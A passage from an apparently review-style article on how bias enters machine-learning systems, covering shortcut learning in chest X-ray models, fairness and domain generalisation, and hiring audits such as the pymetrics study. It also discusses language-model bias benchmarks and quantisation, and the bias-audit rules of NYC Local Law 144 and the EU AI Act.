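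The evidence that training amplifies bias is weaker than Marin-Llobet and colleagues suggest. They cite several studies as showing that models exaggerate the biases of their training data and of the people who produced it, but they describe two of these studies, one on cognitive dissonance and one on moral decisions, as comparisons with human data. A model that is more biased than the participants in an experiment may still match its training text, since people may write more stereotypically than they behave. The reward calculation shows how training could amplify bias, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

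The evidence is clearest that models can form new biases, because no text could have taught a model that the Weki, a fictional group, make good janitors. Training may still have supplied part of the pattern. A model that reassigns a group from doctor to janitor jobs after one failure might be relying on learned ideas about which jobs are alike.

Models may also copy biases from text that describes those biases as errors. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, found that GPT-4o and Qwen followed reports of what other people had done, even when the reports clearly contained no information about those people's preferences. They warn that scientific papers about human biases could become self-fulfilling when models learn from them. Their experiments concerned economic choices, so it is still unknown whether papers about racial or gender stereotypes have this effect.

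These findings are compatible because they concern different stages. Pre-training text appears to supply most of the familiar stereotypes, post-training can strengthen or conceal them, and a model that learns from its own decisions can add others. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also cite hiring experiments in which people adopted the racial preferences of a moderately biased model. If those people's decisions enter later training data, they could contribute to a feedback loop like the one that arises when models train on their own writing.

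### Choosing the ratio in advance

A model's behaviour depends on more than its training data, and developers cannot yet set it reliably by adjusting the data alone. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to draw women in each profession as often as they appear in US labour statistics. Biderman and colleagues describe choosing the share of training images that should show women as an open problem. Using the target share does not work, and they know of no training method that produces the desired result.

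One reason is that no single dataset can be right for all of the image settings discussed earlier. Suppose women are half of all the people in the training images, and the developer wants 30% of the generated pictures of one profession to show women. In the idealised case where a guidance scale of 1 squares the odds and a scale of 2 cubes them, the training images for that profession would have to be about 40% women at a scale of 1 and 43% at a scale of 2. In real models, captions, network size and chance also affect the result.

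Companies have usually responded to bias by adjusting a model's results after training. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. Biderman and colleagues object that this made the pictures more diverse but left the underlying bias in the model.

Biderman and colleagues would like researchers to predict a bias before training, correct it during training and eventually design the training to produce a chosen result. Developers can already predict a model's average loss using formulas fitted to smaller models. To predict social bias in language models, they would also need to know what each stage of training does, since pre-training, human feedback and synthetic text could each strengthen, preserve or weaken existing biases. Biderman and colleagues say that no study has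 yet quantified the whole process linking imbalances in the data to biases in the finished model.

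## Is harmful bias a failure of generalisation?

Some harmful biases arise because a model relies on a pattern that fails for certain people, so a model that generalised better would also be fairer. Others arise because the labels themselves are unjust, and these would remain even if the model predicted its labels perfectly everywhere. Methods for making models work in new conditions can help only with the first kind.

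### A protected attribute as a shortcut

Suppose women are 90% of the pneumonia patients at one hospital but 10% of its healthy patients. A network trained there can lower its loss by treating signs of a female body as evidence of pneumonia. Say it then misses 5% of the pneumonia cases in women and 40% of those in men. At this hospital it misses 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5% of all cases, but at a hospital where women are 10% of the pneumonia patients, it misses 36.5%. The shortcut is unfair to men and makes the network unreliable elsewhere. A network that missed 15% of cases in each sex would miss 15% of all cases at both hospitals.

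Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, proved a general version of this. Their fairness condition, separation, is equalised odds applied to scores: among people with the same true label, scores must have the same distribution in every group. Their robustness condition, risk invariance, requires the average loss to stay the same when the link between group and label changes. If $R_{ay}$ is the average loss for people in group $a$ with label $y$, the loss at a new site $t$ is

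$$R_t = \sum_y P(y)\big[P_t(A=1 \mid y)\,R_{1y} + P_t(A=2 \mid y)\,R_{2y}\big].$$

Separation makes $R_{1y}$ equal to $R_{2y}$, so the mix of groups no longer affects the total.

The reverse does not quite hold, because two groups can have the same average loss but different distributions of scores. However, Makar and D'Amour also proved that the risk-invariant model with the lowest loss satisfies separation. This model estimates the probability of disease using only the features that the disease itself produces.

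These results need several assumptions:

- The disease and the patient's sex both affect the image, but neither affects the other.
- The signs of disease are fully recoverable from the image, and sex does not change them.
- Only the link between sex and disease differs between sites.
- The training data include every combination of sex and diagnosis.

Pneumonia plausibly looks much the same on men's and women's chest X-rays, so diagnosing it from them may come close to meeting these conditions. Heart conditions look very different on children's and adults' electrocardiograms, so the results would not apply across those age groups. The results also do not extend to demographic parity, because if women at a hospital have more pneumonia than men, the best risk-invariant model will give women higher scores on average.

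To test the theory, Makar and D'Amour took 21,232 X-ray studies from CheXpert, a Stanford dataset, and left out healthy women until the sexes were as unbalanced as in the example above. They then tested networks on six mixes, in which women were between 10% and 95% of the pneumonia patients. An ordinary network did best on the mix it was trained on but quickly got worse on the others. A network trained for risk invariance was more stable and came closer to equalised odds than either the ordinary network or one trained directly for separation. A network trained for demographic parity learned to rely on sex in the opposite direction. Because Makar and D'Amour created the imbalance themselves, the experiment shows that the theory works when its assumptions roughly hold, but not how often they hold in real hospitals.

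### Two fields with the same equations

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) described a broader overlap between fairness and domain generalisation, the study of how to train models for settings absent from their training data. Researchers in both fields often try to make a chosen quantity equal across categories. The categories are "environments", such as hospitals, in domain generalisation and demographic groups in fairness.

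| Quantity to equalise | Domain-generalisation method | Fairness counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | Risk Extrapolation | CVaR Fairness |
| Average true outcome among people whom the model represents in the same way | Invariant Risk Minimisation | Group sufficiency, a relative of calibration |
| Average prediction among people with the same true outcome | Predictive Group Invariance | Equalised odds |

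Invariant Risk Minimisation, for example, aims for

$$E[y \mid \Phi(x) = h,\, e_1] = E[y \mid \Phi(x) = h,\, e_2],$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the model's internal representation of input $x$, $h$ is any value it can take, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are two environments. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are racial groups instead of hospitals, the same equation becomes a fairness condition.

Developers often have no record of people's groups, so Creager and colleagues devised a method to infer them. The developer trains an ordinary model, sorts the training examples into two sets in which the model's features relate to the outcome as differently as possible, and then trains a new model to do well on both sets. On a collection of online comments, this raised accuracy at detecting toxicity in the worst-off group from 61.6% to 67.0%, while training with known groups reached 69.8%. The researchers still used group labels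 to tune the models.

The method works best when the ordinary model has relied on the shortcut. In a test with coloured digits, it failed when the ordinary model had learned to use shape instead of colour. The theoretical guarantee for Invariant Risk Minimisation is also narrow, since it requires many environments and linear relationships in the data. *FAIRM* (Li and Zhang, 2024) later introduced a method with fairness and generalisation guarantees that hold if the training environments are diverse enough.

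Someone still has to choose which groups to equalise errors between. Equalising errors between hospitals does not by itself help a racial group that gets worse results at every hospital.

### Harm from a model that generalises well

If a hiring model perfectly copies company managers' bias against women, and next year's applicants resemble last year's, better generalisation will not change how it treats women. If the company opens new offices, better generalisation will only help the model apply the same bias there. In *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) makes the general point that methods for new conditions are not the obvious remedy when training data and deployment data come from the same process.

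The model treats past applicants just as unfairly as new ones. The unfairness therefore doesn't arise when the model generalises from old cases to new ones, and better generalisation cannot remove it. This is true even if the company wanted the best candidates and the model learned a rule the company didn't intend.

A wrong label causes a similar problem. If the care-management software generalised better, it would predict patients' costs accurately at more health systems, but sick Black patients would still get scores that were too low. Checking for invariance would not reveal the error either. With cost as $y$ and race as $e$, the software roughly satisfied the equation above, because Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs. Creager and colleagues cite this case and warn that new algorithms may be unable to reverse unfairness that comes from how a task is defined.

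As Arjovsky notes, no method can generalise without assumptions about how the training data relate to the target. Even if we stretch the word "generalisation" to cover the step from cost to illness, the developer cannot tell from billing records alone how ill a patient with a small bill is, and would need data on health.

When base rates differ, the effect of better generalisation depends on where the hospital's patients come from. Suppose that 30% of women and 10% of men at one hospital have pneumonia, and that a faint shadow is five times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones. By Bayes' rule, a woman with this shadow has a 68% chance of pneumonia and a man has a 36% chance. If the hospital recalls everyone above 50%, it will recall the women with this shadow and miss the sick men who have it. Both probabilities are correct for this hospital, so a model that generalised better to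 its future patients would still make these unequal errors.

However, if the difference between the sexes exists only at this hospital, a model meant for many hospitals should ignore sex. It would give everyone with the shadow a 56% chance, and the hospital would recall them all. Better generalisation would then make the errors more equal but reduce accuracy somewhat at the original hospital. Makar and D'Amour point out that the most accurate model for a single site generally violates separation. Whether making a model fairer reduces its accuracy therefore depends partly on where one measures accuracy.

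### A test with 3,456 models

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied fairness across real hospitals. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of about 357,000 chest X-rays from Boston. The networks covered every combination of four diagnostic tasks, four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex combined with race), six training methods, twelve settings and three random seeds. They then tested the networks on five other collections, including ones from California, Spain and Vietnam.

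They measured a network's fairness gap by comparing how often it missed disease in two groups, such as patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. To find out how much demographic information a network had encoded, they froze its internal features and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict patients' demographic attributes from them.

With ordinary training, the fairness gap for age reached 30 percentage points. Networks that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in recognising X-rays with no disease, 0.71 for race in detecting fluid around the lungs and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung.

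Training methods designed to remove such shortcuts worked well on the Boston data. When detecting enlarged hearts, ordinary networks had a gap of about 20 points between the oldest and youngest groups, and several methods closed it with little loss of overall accuracy. But when recognising X-rays with no disease, fairer networks tended to differ more in calibration between groups, as expected when base rates differ.

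Networks' overall accuracy in Boston was a good guide to their accuracy elsewhere, but their fairness in Boston was often a poor guide to their fairness elsewhere. For each of the 16 pairs of task and attribute, Yang and colleagues correlated the networks' gaps in Boston with their gaps on the other collections. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age, but −0.50 for a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race. It was negative for five of the 16 pairs, so for those pairs the networks that were fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. It was positive but weak for three more.

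Under Makar and D'Amour's assumptions, a network that satisfied separation in Boston would satisfy it everywhere, because within each group, each disease would look the same at every hospital. Real hospitals differ in more ways than these assumptions allow. Yang and colleagues found significant differences between the collections in both disease rates and images. They also set cut-offs separately for each dataset, and a network with equal error rates at one cut-off may have unequal rates at another.

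In one example, poor generalisation clearly produced the unfairness. A network trained on Stanford images to recognise X-rays with no disease had almost no gap between the sexes on Stanford images. On the Boston images, the rate at which it classified sick patients as healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 for men.

Since fairness at the original site was a poor guide, Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing among networks with good overall accuracy. They tested the rules on 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute. On average, choosing the network that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller gaps at new sites than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. The reported p-value, below $10^{-93}$, exaggerates the strength of this evidence. A rank test on 42 results per rule could not produce a value that small, so it apparently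 reflects the 1,000 random resamples that the researchers drew from those results. The 42 combinations also share patients and networks, so they are not independent.

The study could not test for harm from wrong labels, because it counted errors using the datasets' own diagnoses.

### Does the encoding cause the gap?

A correlation of 0.82 does not prove that encoding age causes the fairness gap. A probe shows that a network's features contain information about age, but as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the network may not use it for diagnosis. The networks also had different training settings, which could have affected the encoding and the gap separately. Some signs of disease also reveal age. Enlarged hearts are more common in older people, so a network that measures heart size will encode something about age even if it uses no other sign of ageing.

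A better test is to remove the demographic information and see whether the gap shrinks. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) rotated, stretched and warped training images, which made patients' demographics harder to detect. Differences in error rates fell by 5% between racial groups, 14% between age groups and 22% between the sexes. But distorting an image also changes much else, so the loss of demographic information may not explain the improvement.

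Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, used a more precise intervention. They used existing image models to convert X-rays from 15,000 Stanford patients into lists of numbers, then erased most of the information about age, race and sex that a linear classifier could recover from them. They trained small diagnostic networks on the lists before and after erasure, and compared how often the networks misclassified sick patients as healthy. The gap in this error rate between patients under 40 and the largest age group fell from 16.7 percentage points to 5.4 with BiomedCLIP, and from 13.6 to 10.1 with RAD-DINO.

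This supports the claim that encoded age contributes to the gap better than a correlation would. The evidence that encoded race contributes is weak. With BiomedCLIP, the gap between Black and White patients fell by about half, but the confidence interval included zero, and with RAD-DINO the gap barely changed. Overall accuracy also fell slightly, so the erasure may have removed signs of disease that vary with age.

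Stronger encoding did not always mean a larger gap either. RAD-DINO encoded age more strongly than BiomedCLIP but had a smaller gap for young patients before erasure. On a second dataset, from the National Institutes of Health, Askari and Golnari found smaller gaps with a different pattern, so they did not pool the results. Like Yang and colleagues' tests at new sites, this suggests that a fairness result from one dataset may not hold for another.

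### Who decides what is spurious?

When machine-learning researchers call a correlation spurious, they seldom mean only that it is not causal, and their reasons are not purely technical. Bell and Wang found papers objecting to correlations that fail on new data, that do harm, that are irrelevant to the task (36% of papers), or that a person would not use (18%).

The causal definition would not settle which correlations a model should use. Tides tend to be larger when nights are brighter, because the moon affects both, so a model could predict tides fairly well from the brightness of the night. By contrast, Bell and Wang describe a stable correlation that is harmful to use. Minority groups receive a lot of online abuse, so a toxicity detector can gain accuracy by treating words such as "gay" as signs of toxicity, but it will then also flag harmless posts that contain those words.

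*The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations, defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. But the background predicts the label in 95% of the Waterbirds training images. It is non-predictive only in a different set of images, or if someone has decided that the task is to recognise the bird itself. A birdwatcher who wants to know the most likely species could sensibly consider the habitat.

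Creager and colleagues made such a decision explicitly when they worked with US census data from 1994. In the training data, 31% of non-Black men but only 6% of Black women earned more than $50,000. The figures in the test data were similar, at 30% and 4%, but the researchers still wrote that such correlations "should be considered 'spurious' to mitigate unequal treatment across groups". They then built a version of the data in which the link between group and income was much stronger in training and reversed in testing. An ordinary model got 31% of the test cases right, while theirs got 79%. The reversal was unrealistic, but it let the researchers detect when a model used race and sex in a way they had already judged unacceptable.

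These judgements still depend partly on facts, such as whether a correlation holds at a particular hospital. But people can agree that it holds and still disagree about using it. For example, race may predict a disease because it is linked to poverty, and Yang and colleagues think that whoever deploys a model should decide whether the model may use race as a proxy for such causes.

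## How are the three problems detected in deployed systems?

An auditor who finds that a hiring system rejects more women than men does not yet know why. The training data may have been skewed, the model may have learned a shortcut, or the company may have judged its past applicants unfairly. Different tests help separate these possible causes, and they need different kinds of access.

| Test | What it can reveal | What the auditor needs |
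|---|---|---|
| Compare the data with an outside reference | Dataset bias | The data, and an independent measure of what they represent |
| Compare selection or error rates by group | A gap between groups | Decisions and group membership, plus true outcomes for error rates |
| Change only a name or attribute | Direct dependence on that detail | Permission to submit test cases |
| Test at a new site, or break a correlation | Misgeneralisation | Correctly labelled cases from elsewhere, or the means to retrain the model |

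### Checking the data against the world

Suppose an employer trains a hiring model on 50 of its current staff as examples of good workers. Ten are women, although women make up 40% of qualified workers in the area. A random sample of 50 qualified workers would contain 20 women on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50 \times 0.4 \times 0.6} \approx 3.5$, so chance is unlikely to explain a sample with only ten. The data misrepresent the qualified workforce but may accurately represent the company's own staff. An auditor therefore has to decide which population the data should represent before checking whether they do.

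Counting women doesn't test the labels. Some of the current staff may be poor workers, and some rejected applicants might have been better, but the employer never sees rejected applicants at work. HR Dive reports that Sarah Bana, a professor at Chapman University, suggests letting a random subset of applicants through the first stage and seeing how they fare. If many of the low scorers do well, the screen is rejecting good people. The subset has to be random because managers would otherwise let through the low scorers who look promising for other reasons.

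### The four-fifths rule

Comparing groups takes less information, because an auditor can calculate selection rates without knowing who would have done the job well. American regulators use a rule of thumb for this. Let $s_g$ be the share of group $g$ that an employer selects, and $s_{\max}$ the share for the group it selects most often. The impact ratio is

$$r_g = \frac{s_g}{s_{\max}}.$$

A ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, suggests "adverse impact" if the difference is also statistically significant. The usual test divides the difference in rates by its standard error,

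$$z = \frac{s_{\max} - s_g}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_{\max}} + \frac{1}{n_g}\right)}},$$

where $n_{\max}$ and $n_g$ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups and $\hat p$ is the selection rate for both groups together. A value of at least 1.96 counts as significant. If an employer selects 50% of one group and 35% of another, the impact ratio is 0.7. With 20 applicants in each group, $z$ is only 0.96, so the gap could easily be luck. With 200 in each, it is 3.0.

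The rule is a loose form of demographic parity. Failing it can start an investigation but does not prove that the employer broke the law, because the employer may be able to show that the test serves a business need.

The result also depends on which applicants the auditor counts together. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people apply for two jobs:

| | Group A | Group B | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
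| Job 1 | 240 of 800 pass (30%) | 40 of 200 pass (20%) | 0.67, for B |
| Job 2 | 160 of 200 pass (80%) | 480 of 800 pass (60%) | 0.75, for B |
| Both jobs | 400 of 1,000 pass (40%) | 520 of 1,000 pass (52%) | 0.77, for A |

Group B does worse in each job but better overall, because most of its members applied for the job that is easier to get. All three differences are statistically significant. An auditor who pooled the jobs would miss the adverse impact against B and report adverse impact against A instead.

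### The pymetrics study

Pooling hid gaps in a real hiring system. The company pymetrics sells hiring assessments in which applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks, trust and planning ability. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained its records from December 2018 to December 2022, which covered 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Their agreement with pymetrics let the company remove confidential information from the paper but not veto the findings.

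For each client, pymetrics trained a model to tell at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and Bommasani and colleagues counted a score below 0.5 as "do not recommend", following the company's practice in published analyses. On average, 41.8% of applications scored below 0.5. Some clients divided the scores more finely, and the researchers did not see the final hiring decisions. They argue that employers were very likely to reject anyone the model did not recommend, because each position drew about 2,400 applications.

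Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, well above the four-fifths threshold, and pymetrics had reached the same conclusion in its own published analysis. But American guidelines apply the rule to each job, so the researchers tested every position with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race. Because testing hundreds of positions will flag some by chance, they used a standard correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%.

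| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Applications to those positions | 39,986 (25.9%) | 115,317 (14.7%) |
| People who applied to at least one | 36,921 (30.7%) | 105,118 (18.5%) |
| Shortfall in recommendations | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Only four positions showed adverse impact against White applicants and six against Hispanic applicants. Without the correction, the count would rise from 82 to 136 positions for Black applicants and from 47 to 75 for Asian applicants.

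The shortfall is the number of extra recommendations a group would have received if the models had recommended it as often as the top group in each flagged position:

$$\sum_{j \in \text{flagged}} n_{gj}\,\big(s_{\max,j} - s_{gj}\big)$$

Here $n_{gj}$ is the number of applications from group $g$ to position $j$, and $s_{gj}$ is the share recommended. The Asian shortfall is larger because far more Asian people applied. Dividing 29,320 by 115,317 gives an average gap of 25 percentage points in the flagged positions, compared with 5 points in the pooled figures. The shortfall counts lost recommendations rather than lost jobs, because human recruiters still screened the recommended applicants.

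These totals could be too high or too low. In each position, groups are compared with whichever group did best, and a small group may do best partly by luck, which inflates the gap. But about 60% of applicants did not report their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make their totals too low, because many affected applicants go uncounted and many positions had too few applicants of known race to test.

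The study shows a gap but not its cause. The games did not ask about race, and pymetrics aimed to remove bias from each model before using it. Applicants may have differed from the people pymetrics tested its models on, which would be a distribution shift. The employees chosen as examples may also have been a poor guide to who could do the job. The researchers had no measure of applicants' ability, so they could not distinguish between these explanations or tell whether a fairer model would have served employers equally well.

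Bana, one of the researchers, told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that she had expected the company's tools to exemplify best practice, because it had published audits showing no measurable bias. Lichtenberg's *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026) reports that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Several accounts of the study confuse applications with applicants. For example, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the 26% as a share of Black applicants, but it is the share of their applications, and the share of applicants is 31%.

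### Rejection by every employer

The same records included people who applied to several employers. Applicants' game results stayed on file for 330 days, and at least 42 models served more than one company, so someone who applied within that time to two companies that shared a model got the same score from both.

Such exact repeats were rare, but different models also tended to reject the same people. Of those who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If four employers had each turned down 41.8% of applicants independently, the figure would have been $0.418^4$, or about 3%. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's actual rejection rate, and also found that more applicants were rejected from every position than independent decisions would produce. Only 522 people applied for exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, about 21 people, received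 no recommendation.

The models always give the same output for the same input, so the researchers could also test what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. They had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through its other models and got usable results for 939 people and 495 models. Each of these people was recommended by at least 52 models. But people who applied only to positions connected to their original choices would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

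Bommasani and colleagues attribute the extra rejections to employers' shared reliance on one vendor. To support this, they reanalysed an experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, and found that the rate of complete rejection matched what independent decisions would produce. However, Kline and colleagues had made their fictitious applicants equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and even employers that don't share a tool will tend to reject the weakest ones. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the pattern came from the shared vendor. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their lack of data on ability affects this finding, though not the one on adverse impact.

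### Changing one detail

Kline and colleagues tested whether employers respond to an applicant's name. An auditor can test a model the same way by submitting two applications that differ only in the name. If the score changes, the name caused the change, because nothing else differed. This is stronger evidence of causation than a difference in selection rates, which could reflect differences between the applicants.

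A single run of the test is reliable only if the model gives consistent answers. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources* investigated two recruitment platforms in 2026 and found that the same algorithm could give identical CVs different scores on different attempts. If a platform's scores for one CV vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, two identical CVs will typically differ by about 7 points, so a gap between one pair with different names is weak evidence of bias. Averaging over 100 pairs reduces the noise to about 0.7 points, which is low enough to detect a bias of 2 points.

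A paired test also covers only the detail that the auditor changes, so a clean result rules out direct dependence on that detail but not unequal treatment through other features. A model that ignores names may still react to a women's college or, as the experiments with African-American English showed, to dialect. The pymetrics games had no names for an auditor to swap.

### Shortcut testing

To detect misgeneralisation, an auditor needs cases where the intended rule and the suspected shortcut give different answers. Data from a new hospital may include such cases, as in the X-ray studies, or the auditor can create them by breaking the correlation, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin. A drop in accuracy on these cases shows that the learned rule does not generalise to them, but it does not show whether a particular attribute is responsible for unfair errors.

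A probe cannot answer that question either, because a network may encode a patient's age without using it in a harmful way. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, therefore changed how strongly networks encoded an attribute and checked whether their unfairness changed with it. They call the method ShorT. Their main example was a network that looks for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays:

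1. **Measure the encoding.** Train the network to diagnose, then train a probe to predict age from its internal features. The probe's average error was 11.9 years. Guessing the average age gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained specifically to predict age had an error of 6.4, so the diagnostic network had learned something about age without being asked to.
2. **Measure the unfairness.** Calculate how much the network's true-positive and false-positive rates change with the patient's age.
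3. **Vary the encoding.** Retrain the network with a second output that predicts age. Rewarding good age predictions makes the shared features carry more information about age, and reversing that training signal removes some of it. The researchers used 25 strengths and trained five networks at each, or 125 in all.
4. **Compare.** Discard the networks that diagnose poorly and check whether those that encode more age are also less fair. If they are, the network is probably using age as a shortcut.

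On the original images, the rank correlation between age-prediction error and unfairness was −0.22. A larger error indicates weaker encoding of age, so networks that encoded age more weakly tended to be fairer. The researchers then tested the method by changing the strength of the shortcut. Patients with fluid were originally about 3 years older on average than those without. When they dropped images until the difference was 11 years, the correlation strengthened to −0.67. When they removed the difference, the correlation was no longer statistically significant.

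How strongly a network encoded age was, on its own, a poor guide to how much its performance varied with patients' age. Among networks that could predict age to within about nine years, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age for those trained on the balanced data and 47% for those trained on the skewed data.

Brown and colleagues also found a shortcut based on race in networks trained to detect enlarged hearts. Some of the retrained networks were fairer than the original and equally accurate, so the test can also produce a better model.

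In a skin-disease model, however, the test found no significant link between changes in how the model encoded age and changes in its unfairness. The model was much less likely to recognise acne in older patients. Acne patients were 18.6 years younger on average than the others, so age could have served as a shortcut, but the researchers conclude that something else caused the unfairness.

That conclusion is less secure than the positive findings. The correlation for acne was −0.18, close to the −0.22 that counted as a shortcut for fluid around the lungs, but only the latter passed the usual significance threshold. That threshold is partly arbitrary because the sample size is the number of trained networks, not patients, so training more networks would make a weak correlation significant. The test also requires retraining the model, which most outside auditors cannot do.

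ShorT also requires the auditor to name the suspect attribute in advance. In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) introduced a method that can find attributes nobody has named. They trained a simple classifier on labelled images to separate those a model got right from those it got wrong. For a test with faces, they strengthened a link between age and gender in the training data, so that old women and young men were rare. These two groups made up 33% of the data but 89% of the images the method flagged as likely errors. The method does not need group labels, but it does need correct answers, so it would miss a mistake that the model shares with the labels.

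### What language-model benchmarks miss

Developers often check language models for bias with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, show that the form of the question can decide the result. They asked models about one group at a time ("Should the school hire Mary?") and then made them choose ("Who should be hired? A: Mary, B: James"). The questions did not contain enough information to favour either answer. For each format, the researchers calculated a parity gap,

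$$\text{PG} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\big[P^{+}(c) - P^{-}(c)\big],$$

where $C$ is the set of questions, and $P^{+}$ and $P^{-}$ are the probabilities that the model favours each of the two options. A gap of 0 means equal treatment, and a gap of 1 or −1 means that the model always favours the same side.

On a test about who should receive some advantage, Llama 3.1 70B had a gender gap of about zero when it considered people singly, but 0.77 when it had to choose between a woman and a man, which means it picked the woman about 88% of the time. The direction of the gap varied between tests, and on others the models followed traditional stereotypes. Across ten models, comparing people generally produced larger gaps than considering them singly, but this difference disappeared when the question contained enough information to determine the answer. Asking models to reason step by step widened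 the gaps further. Llama's gap was 0.77 with step-by-step reasoning and 0.24 when it answered directly.

Marcuzzi and colleagues recommend direct comparison as a stress test for hidden bias, but a large gap in a forced choice can come from a tiny preference. Suppose a model rates Mary at 0.71 and James at 0.70 and recommends anyone above 0.5. It recommends both when it assesses them separately, but picks Mary every time when it must choose between them. The separate assessments are more relevant to a system that checks whether applicants meet a minimum standard, and the direct comparison to one that fills a single vacancy.

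Some benchmarks also let a model decline to answer and count this as a sign of fairness. Llama declined about 92% of the forced choices about advantages but still had a gap of 33 percentage points in the choices it did make, so a high refusal rate doesn't prove neutrality. In Marcuzzi and colleagues' own figures for gender, the option to decline shifted the gap by more than 5 points in 23 of 50 combinations of model and test. On BBQ, a benchmark about stereotypes, the gap shrank by more than 5 points in nine of ten models. These figures contradict their description of the effect as marginal and their claim that it rarely exceeded 5 points. The experiments covered only models with downloadable weights, so they don't show how leading closed models would behave.

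A benchmark result may not apply to the version of a model that a company runs. Companies often "quantise" a model to save memory, storing each parameter in fewer bits, such as 4 or 8 instead of 16. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared the answers of 50 quantised versions of ten models with those of the originals on 13 tests. On one test, in which another model judged the answers, 21% of answers changed between biased and unbiased even where the overall score did not change significantly. On two multiple-choice tests, which needed no such judge, 13% to 14% changed.

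The overall bias score can stay the same after quantisation because changes in individual answers cancel out. If a model gives 300 biased answers to 1,000 questions, and quantisation makes 100 of those unbiased and 100 previously unbiased answers biased, the total is still 300. Answers the original model was uncertain about changed most often, presumably because small rounding errors can change which option is chosen when the options are nearly tied.

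Some of these changes favoured one group over another. Across the quantised versions of Qwen 2.5 14B, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3% while those about men rose by 7%. Hua and colleagues also report a fall of 14.1% and a rise of 18.6% "within the same model", but their detailed results show these came from different models. Storing parameters in 8 bits significantly changed about 2% of the bias scores, compared with 9% to 13% for the 4-bit methods. Larger models were not consistently more stable, although the largest tested had only 14 billion parameters. A developer who quantises a model should therefore test the quantised version for bias, separately for each group.

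### What the law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 allows employers to use an automated tool for employment decisions only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public and candidates have received certain notices, according to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* says that the audit must report selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. The law does not require the tool to pass the four-fifths test. Mondaq's *New York City Releases Final Rules Implementing Local Law 144* notes that an auditor may use test data instead of historical data but must explain why and describe where the data came from. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

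This law covers gaps in selection but not their causes, and an audit can miss the gaps too. The city's guidance allows a vendor to supply data from several employers, and its worked example appears to combine all of that data. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors calculate the ratios separately for each position. They also cite research that found the law had limited effect because employers have discretion over whether their tools fall within its scope.

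The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to covering the causes. It treats most systems for recruiting or selecting workers as high-risk, and Article 10 requires their training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Providers must also examine the data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The natural way to check whether data are representative is to compare them with an outside reference.

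Article 15 requires the finished system to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout its life, and the provider must state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs will feed back into its future inputs, as in the policing example. Neither article specifies which groups must have equal error rates, or how close to equal those rates must be.

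For high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring, these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the EU moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

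## How are they mitigated, and do the fixes last?

A developer can address these problems by changing the data, the training or the outputs, and the right choice depends on the cause. Extra scans from South would correct the mix of patients in the pneumonia data, but they would not reveal the cases that doctors missed. No technique can settle which error rates a hospital ought to equalise. A fix can also pass the developer's own tests and then stop working when the population, the prompt or the model changes.

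### Changing the data

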